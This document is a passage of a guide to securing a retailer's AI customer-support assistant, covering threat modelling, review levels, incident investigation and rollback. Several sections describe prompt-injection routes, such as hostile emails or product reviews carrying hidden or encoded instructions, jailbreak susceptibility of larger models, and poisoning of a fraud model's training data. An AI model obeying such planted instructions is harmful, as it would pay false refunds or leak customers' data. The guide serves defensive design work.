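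| What data leaves the company | Remove card numbers and addresses before text goes to the provider | Nobody can recall the 730,000 emails already sent |
| How the code calls the model | Send every call through one internal interface, and keep prompts and tests in the retailer's own files | Developers have to find and rewrite calls throughout the product |
| What the logs record | Store the versions, inputs and tool calls behind each decision | Investigators can't recover what nobody recorded |
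| What data trains the models | Check that the retailer may use it for training | The retailer may have to retrain a model or stop using it |

Google warns that training a model on people's data without proper consent can break regulations, and that the resulting model may not be usable.

Permissions tend to grow because people add them to solve immediate problems and have little incentive to remove them. The retailer could log which permissions the assistant uses in its first month and withdraw the rest before anyone depends on them.

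With a single interface for model calls, developers may also lose features that only one provider offers, because the interface makes all providers look alike to the rest of the code. This is a small loss for an assistant that reads emails and calls a few tools.

### Eight steps from proposal to retirement

The security team can schedule its work for when developers make these decisions. The meeting times below are assumptions for a project of the retailer's size.

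| Step | Who attends | What they decide | What they write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal (1 hour) | Product manager, lead developer, support manager, security engineer | Whether the task suits an AI system, and what the system must never do | One page with the purpose, the data, the actions and the owner |
| Threat model (3 hours) | The same four, a data scientist and a support agent | Which risks call for a different design | A diagram of the data flows, and a list of scenarios with an owner for each |
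| Choice of supplier (2 hours) | Lead developer, security engineer, lawyer, buyer | Provider, host and fallback, and which data may leave | The reasons, and a dated copy of the terms |
| Architecture (3 hours) | Two developers, data scientist, security engineer | Permissions, limits in code, logs and the off switch | A list of permissions and a description of each log |
| Test plan (2 hours) | Lead developer, data scientist, support agent, security engineer | The tests, the pass marks and who may overrule them | The release gate |
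| Launch (1 hour) | Product manager, lead developer, support manager, security engineer, engineer on call | Whether to start, with how much traffic and which powers | The version of every part, and the risks accepted |
| Later changes | The developer and a colleague; a security engineer for risky changes | How much review the change needs | The change, its test results and who approved it |
| Retirement (1 hour) | Lead developer, security engineer, privacy officer | What to delete, keep or hand over | The access revoked and the data deleted |

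The six meetings before launch take 55 staff hours, 12 of them the security engineer's, plus the time to write up the results.

The support agent attends because someone who reads customers' emails all day knows tricks that developers have never seen. Microsoft (2026) similarly says that its own security reviews used to leave out business processes and user experience design, but that AI risks often begin there.

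Someone also needs to make the final decision when the group disagrees. The product manager could accept ordinary risks in writing, with a name and an expiry date for each. The security engineer could stop the launch if the assistant does something on the "never" list. The group should set its pass marks before it sees any results, because a team with a launch date to meet will be tempted to decide that whatever it scored, say 97%, is good enough.

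At launch, the retailer's assistant should have fewer powers than the design allows. Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), advises organisations to introduce agents in stages and limit them to low-risk tasks. The assistant could draft replies for staff for two weeks before it pays its first refund.

Retiring an AI system is easy to skip because the people who built it have usually moved on. The Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency warns that agents can keep their access if nobody shuts them down properly. The retailer should revoke the assistant's tokens on its last day and delete its stored files and fine-tuned weights, but keep records of its refund decisions for as long as customers can dispute them.

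### A threat model built around expected changes

In threat modelling, a team works out what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it, ideally while the design can still change. Microsoft, in a guide to threat modelling for AI, recommends starting with what needs protection and leaving the attacks for later. It also recommends asking which actions the system should never take. At the retailer, the things to protect are its money, its customers' data and the safety of anyone who bought a dangerous product. The assistant must never:

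- pay more than $100 on an order without a person's approval;
- show one customer another customer's data;
- close a report of a dangerous product that no person has read;
- let a customer believe it is human.

Next, the group diagrams how data moves through the system. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends recording data flows, tool permissions and trust boundaries during design. A trust boundary is a point where material from a less trusted source enters. The assistant has one at the inbox, and the fraud model has one where customers' claims enter its training data. The group should work from the real system as soon as a prototype exists. A developer can print the full text the model receives for one email, which may include old instructions that everyone thought were gone.

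An ordinary threat model describes one version of a system. The retailer can keep its threat model useful for longer by listing the changes it expects to the system and asking what could go wrong if each happened tomorrow.

| Expected change | How often | What could go wrong | What the design does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New snapshot | Every few months | Hidden instructions that the old model couldn't read now work | Pinned version, release gate, limits in code |
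| Provider tightens a classifier | At any time | Reports of dangerous products get no answer | Code sends every refusal to a person and raises an alert if refusals double |
| Fraud model retrains | Weekly | Small false claims teach it to pass bigger ones | Known frauds in the release tests, and a limit on each day's total refunds |
| Support staff edit the refund rules | Weekly | Two harmless rules combine into a loophole | Reviewers compare rules that rely on the same facts |
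| Developers add a tool | A few times a year | A hostile email can trigger a new kind of action | New tools start as read-only |
| Developers add a source of text | A few times a year | Outsiders can reach the model without sending an email | The model that reads the new text has no tools |
| Provider withdraws the model | About once a year | An untested fallback pays refunds | Restricted mode |
| A supplier suffers a breach | Unpredictable | A thief copies customer records with the assistant's token | A daily limit on lookups, and one command that revokes the token |
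| Holiday rush | Yearly | Tired staff approve claims without reading them | Extra staff, and a slower queue when claims pile up |

A better model can open a new route of attack. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses. They note that larger models can often read encoded text that smaller ones can't, so an instruction that the retailer's old model couldn't decode might work on the new one. They also found that larger models in the same family were generally better at following instructions, which may make them easier to jailbreak.

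The holiday rush changes no software at all, but it weakens human approval, which several of the other safeguards depend on.

The danger of adding a source of text is easy to underestimate. Suppose the retailer wants the assistant to read product reviews so it can tell customers whether a jacket runs small. A hostile review of a popular jacket would reach the model in every conversation innocent customers had about that jacket, perhaps 40 a day, whereas a hostile email affects only the conversation it arrives in.

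The retailer could have a separate model with no tools read the reviews. A summary written by that model could pass the hostile instruction along, so the code should accept only a few fixed answers, such as "runs small", "true to size" or "runs large". The main assistant would then never see a reviewer's own words, but it also couldn't tell a customer that the zip tends to break. The product manager may decide that the feature isn't worth building with that limitation.

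### Ranking the scenarios

Risk managers usually rank risks by multiplying harm by likelihood. Microsoft argues in its threat-modelling guide that this fails for systems that handle huge numbers of requests, because even unlikely events keep happening. At the retailer, an error in one email out of 100,000 would occur about seven times a year. Microsoft would rank risks by severity and use likelihood to choose how to respond to them.

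Suppose one email in 1,000 leads to a wrong refund of $30, which costs the retailer about $22,000 a year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a leak that costs $2 million, or $20,000 a year on average. The average costs are similar, but the retailer can absorb the wrong refunds and reduce them with automatic checks, while the leak could put it out of business. It should deal with the leak first, through strict limits on lookups and a person on call. Multiplying probability by cost is still a reasonable way to decide how much to spend on everyday errors.

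### Events that reopen the threat model

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines threat modelling as work for the design and development phases. That is too narrow for a system that changes every week. According to a consultancy's summary, Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, the standard does expect organisations to treat major updates as significant changes and reassess their security measures. A company still has to decide what counts as major. The retailer could reopen its threat model after any of these events:

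- a new tool, a wider permission or a higher limit;
- a new source of text or training data;
- a new group of users, such as business customers who place $20,000 orders;
- a new supplier, or an existing one that starts keeping data for longer;
- a model with a new ability, such as reading images;
- the removal of a step in which a person used to check the result;
- an incident, or a published attack on a similar system.

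A new model snapshot that adds no abilities needs only the release gate. When the threat model has to be reopened, two or three people can usually go through the affected scenarios in under an hour, without repeating the three-hour meeting. Small edits can add up without any one of them triggering a review, so the group should also read through all the changes once a quarter.

People will forget to update the threat model when they are busy. When Microsoft introduced an investigation playbook in June 2026, it wrote that organisations were adding AI to their work faster than most security teams could update their threat models, according to TechInformed. The retailer can store its threat model alongside the code and have the release system reject any new tool submitted without an edit to that file. A developer could get round this with a meaningless edit, but the reviewer would see it.

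### Which changes need a security reviewer?

Most changes to the assistant are too small to need a security engineer. The retailer could sort them into three levels:

| Level of review | Typical changes | What happens before release | Security team's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Greeting, help page, weekly fraud model | A short set of tests, and a colleague's ordinary approval | None, except for spot checks |
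| Developer trained in security | New snapshot, rewritten prompt, cheaper routing | The full release gate; a trained developer from another team reads the failures | 1 hour for questions |
| Full review | New tool, new data source, higher refund limit, new way to prove identity | The full gate, a reopened threat model and new attacks aimed at the change | 6 hours |

The release system can initially sort changes by the files they touch. Any change to permissions, payments or identity checks goes to full review. The author of a change may move it to a stricter level of review but needs a security engineer's agreement to move it to a looser one.

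Badagi and colleagues recommend an automatic evaluation after every change to the code, the model version or the prompt. The retailer's full gate costs about $114 each time, so using it for 40 changes a month would cost $4,560, several times what the assistant costs to run. If 25 of those changes need only a short test, which costs $12 for 600 runs, the monthly total falls to $2,010. However, the short test will miss some problems that the full gate would have found.

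### Forty changes a month and 80 hours

Suppose a security team has 80 hours a month for reviews, and developers submit 40 changes a month that each get a six-hour review. Reviewing them all would take 240 hours, so the team could review about 13 a month and the other 27 or so would join the queue. After three months, 80 changes would be waiting, and developers would have started looking for ways to bypass the queue.

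Automation alone doesn't solve this. If better tools cut each review from six hours to two, the 40 changes would take exactly 80 hours, with nothing left for incidents or new projects. Sorting the changes helps more:

| Work | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| 5 full reviews at 6 hours | 30 |
| Questions about 10 changes that trained developers review | 10 |
| Upkeep of the automatic tests | 20 |
| Total | 60 |

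The team should avoid filling the remaining 20 hours with more reviews, because each review would then wait much longer to start. In a simple queueing model, where reviews arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average length of a review, where u is the share of the team's time already in use. With 80 hours a month, the team takes about 1.6 working days to complete a six-hour review. The average wait is three times that at 75% use, or about a week, and 19 times that at 95% use, or about six weeks.

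Sorting also creates a security risk. The two lower levels would cover 35 changes a month, or 420 a year. If 1% of those needed a full review, about four risky changes a year would go out without one. The team could spend seven of its spare hours each month spot-checking one in five lower-level changes. It would expect to catch only about one of the four that way, so the limits in code have to contain the rest.

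These hours are assumptions, and a company should replace them with its own records after a few months. Even Microsoft has had to make similar choices. Between 2021 and October 2024, its red team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues write that fully manual testing had become impractical. The team built an open-source tool, PyRIT, to automate part of the work, but still relies on human judgement.

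### Finding the cause of an incident

Suppose support staff notice on Monday morning that the assistant has been refunding opened headphones, which the retailer's rules don't allow. Since Friday, a developer has shortened the prompt, the retailer has switched to a new model snapshot, support staff have rewritten a help page, and the fraud model has been retrained. The provider may have changed something as well.

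Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends having at least one way to contain an incident within 60 minutes, without waiting for a diagnosis. At the retailer, the engineer on call can stop the losses by switching off the refund tool and leaving the assistant to draft replies. In a companion article on AI incidents, Microsoft stresses that one person must be in command, but needn't be the deepest technical expert. The retailer's commander should have someone copy the logs and current settings before anyone starts repairs, since a hasty repair can destroy the evidence.

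Each suspect leaves different traces:

| Suspect | What to compare | What to swap in a test copy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version named in each response | The previous snapshot |
| Prompt or rules | The hash of the instructions the model received | Friday's prompt and rules |
| Data | The documents fetched for each case, and the fraud model's training set | Last week's help pages, then last week's fraud model |
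| Provider's service | The changelog, the status page and the daily tests for changes | The same model on another host |

The logs show what changed but not which change mattered. To find out, the retailer can rerun the bad cases in a test copy that moves no money, restoring one part at a time. Suppose it takes 20 of the wrongly refunded claims and runs each ten times:

| Setup | Wrong refunds in 200 runs |
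|---|---|
| Everything as on Monday | 124 |
| Friday's prompt | 119 |
| Last week's fraud model | 121 |
| Last week's help page | 6 |
| Previous snapshot | 9 |

The prompt and the fraud model do not appear to be causing the problem. Restoring the old version of either the help page or the snapshot nearly ends it, so the fault requires both changes. Perhaps the new page contains a promise that the retailer will "always make it right", and this wording leads the new snapshot to stop applying the exclusions. The page had passed the short test, which contained no claims for excluded goods. Microsoft warns in both of its articles that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without finding a single defect. The retailer could rewrite the page the same day, then add tests in which a help page contradicts the refund rules.

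If restoring earlier versions of the retailer's own components made no difference, the provider's service would be the most likely cause. The retailer can't restore the provider's old classifier or router, but it can try the same model on another host, send the provider a few failing examples and keep the refund tool off in the meantime.

Microsoft divides the repair into three stages. Responders contain the problem in the first hour. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases and widen the temporary blocks. The lasting fix may take days or weeks. On the first day, the retailer would search every refund since Friday for other excluded goods, because staff may have noticed only the headphones.

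After each stage, Microsoft recommends a watch period to confirm that the fix holds. This period should be longer for rarer faults. If the fault affected one email in 500, the retailer would expect four cases a day if the fix had failed, so a single clean day is good evidence that it works. If the fault affected one in 10,000, the retailer would need about 15 clean days to be 95% confident, assuming that staff would notice every case.

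All of this depends on logs, but detailed logs put customers' privacy at risk. Microsoft advises resolving that conflict before an incident. The retailer could keep the full text of emails and replies for 30 days, then only the versions, tool calls and amounts for a year. If it discovered an attack 45 days later, it would know which refunds the assistant had paid but not what the attacker wrote. Keeping the full text for a year would preserve the attacker's messages, but would also expose about 12 times as much customer correspondence if the logs were stolen.

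Microsoft also suggests running at least one exercise a year with an AI-specific scenario. The headphones case would suit this, because a team that stops investigating once it has blamed the newest model would restore the old snapshot and leave the misleading page in place for the next upgrade.

### What a rollback has to restore

Restoring only the part that changed last can create a combination that nobody has ever tested. A prompt from March may refer to a tool that developers renamed in April. The retailer should therefore save each approved version of the assistant as one package and restore it as one. The package needs to contain:

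- the model's identifier, the routing rules and the list of fallback models;
- the prompt, the refund rules and the descriptions of the tools;
- the code of the tools, with their permissions and limits;
- the help pages and the index that the assistant searches;
- the retailer's own classifiers;
- the fraud model, with its input code and threshold.

Staff should take over any conversations that were under way during the fault, because the restored version will read the faulty version's messages and may act on them. If the faulty version told a customer that a refund was approved, for example, the restored version may issue it.

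The Digital Transformation Agency recommends restoring the last known safe state, which may be older than last week's version. An old package will lack every security fix made since, so the retailer needs a list of those fixes and must reapply them before turning the refund tool back on.

A rollback can't restore everything. The provider may have retired the old snapshot, and it will use its current classifiers whatever the retailer restores. Customers will also have already received the replies and the money, so the retailer needs to list the people affected and decide what to tell them. It would probably let customers keep mistaken refunds of $40, but it must contact anyone whose data went to a stranger.

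To practise, the retailer could restore an old package in its test copy every quarter and record how long it takes.

### Official guidance and red teams' accounts

Official guidance and companies' published experience agree on the main points. Of the 13 principles in ETSI's standard, nine cover design or development, one covers deployment, two cover maintenance and one covers the end of a system's life. Wired-Gov reports that the standard builds on earlier guidelines from British and American agencies and on a British code of practice.

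In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). It points out that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them, so a phishing email could cause an agent that monitors an inbox to download malware. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the guidance recommends building in security controls from the outset. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies also want people to keep approving high-impact actions.

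The advice differs most on speed. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association for security professionals, the agencies tell organisations to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains". Microsoft, describing its own development process, puts more weight on keeping developers moving. It recommends automation, templates and guidance that feels like partnership, with security staff and engineers doing the threat modelling together. The retailer can follow the agencies' advice for anything that moves money, and Microsoft's for changes such as a new greeting.

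In this plan, red teams join after the first meetings. NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, has a red team that assesses the company's AI systems before they reach production. The team reports repeatedly finding some of the same weaknesses, such as software that runs whatever code a language model writes. A developer who knew about that weakness at the design stage could avoid it with almost no extra work. The team's list of common weaknesses is therefore most useful to companies that read it before they start building.

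Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that a red team start with the possible harm and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. They also recommend testing the whole system rather than the model alone, because many attacks combine several weaknesses. At Microsoft, the red team stays independent by only identifying risks and leaving the fixes to the product teams, which have the resources to make them. If the retailer has just two security engineers, one could help design the assistant while the other stays out of the design and attacks the assistant before launch.

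### Does early security work save money?

Security teams often justify early involvement by claiming that a flaw costs many times more to fix late than early. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation for this claim to a 1981 book by the engineer Barry Boehm or to related work. Boehm's data came from large systems of the 1970s and showed costs rising up to a hundredfold before delivery.

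Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had recorded their working time and when each flaw was introduced and removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of flaws it removed.

| Where the flaw began | Median time to fix in an early review | Median time to fix in system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
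| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

None of these increases was statistically significant. The only clear increase was for flaws from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes when individual components were tested. The slowest fixes didn't take drastically longer at later stages either. The slowest tenth of requirements flaws took at least 42 minutes to fix in an early review and at least 126 minutes in system testing.

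The study has limits that matter here. All the projects used the same disciplined method, the Team Software Process, in which developers check their own work and each other's at every stage. These developers removed 44% of flaws before coding began. Half the projects lasted 61 days or less, and the data stop before delivery. The researchers didn't separate serious flaws from trivial ones and had no category for security flaws. They also accept that bad early decisions about a system's architecture may still be too expensive to change.

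So the retailer shouldn't justify its early meetings by claiming that every late fix is expensive. A developer could probably add a missing identity check in an afternoon, before or after launch. But if thieves find the gap first, it costs $4,000 a day until someone notices. The expense comes from the harm done before the fix and from irreversible decisions, neither of which the study measured.

This also suggests that the group can spend its early meetings on permissions, data, suppliers and logs, and leave the flaws that launch tests will catch to those tests. Such flaws take little more work to fix at that point than at the design stage.

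There is little direct evidence for AI systems. NVIDIA's red team says that fixing the common weaknesses during development can make these applications much more secure, but this judgement is based on the team's experience and doesn't cover cost. Microsoft, which sells security products, gives no figures for time saved or flaws avoided in its account of its process. The retailer could collect some of its own evidence by recording when each security flaw arose, when someone found it, what it cost customers and how many hours the fix took.

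### Delay and missing expertise

Developers may object that this will slow them down, and for some changes it will. The 55 hours of meetings before launch equal about 4% of four developers' working time over two months. After launch, 25 of the 40 monthly changes go ahead without waiting for the security team. The five that need a full review wait about a week. If a new address tool would save support staff ten hours a week, they would lose those ten hours during the wait, while one redirected laptop would cost the retailer $900.

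Microsoft's threat-modelling guidance lists drawbacks that continue after the review, including extra complexity, slower responses and the work of logging and human approval. A company whose assistant only suggests recipes could reasonably skip most of the eight steps, but it would still need to decide which data leaves the company and how long to keep it.

Many security staff don't understand machine learning, which is a second objection, but they already know a lot of what the work requires. Limiting tokens, locking library versions and reading logs are ordinary security tasks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as mathematical ones that need full access to the model, and sometimes better.

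Some questions need a data scientist, such as whether a training set looks poisoned or whether a drop in refusals is more than chance. NVIDIA built its red team from attack specialists and data scientists. Google wrote its primer for both security staff and AI developers so that each group could learn how the other's choices create risks. According to AI News, ETSI's standard requires security training suited to each person's role.

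The retailer could send three developers on a one-time, two-day security course, which would take 48 hours of their combined time. A data scientist could also spend a morning each month going through the latest training run with the security engineers. After a few of these sessions, the engineers should at least know which questions to ask when the fraud model starts passing claims it used to stop.
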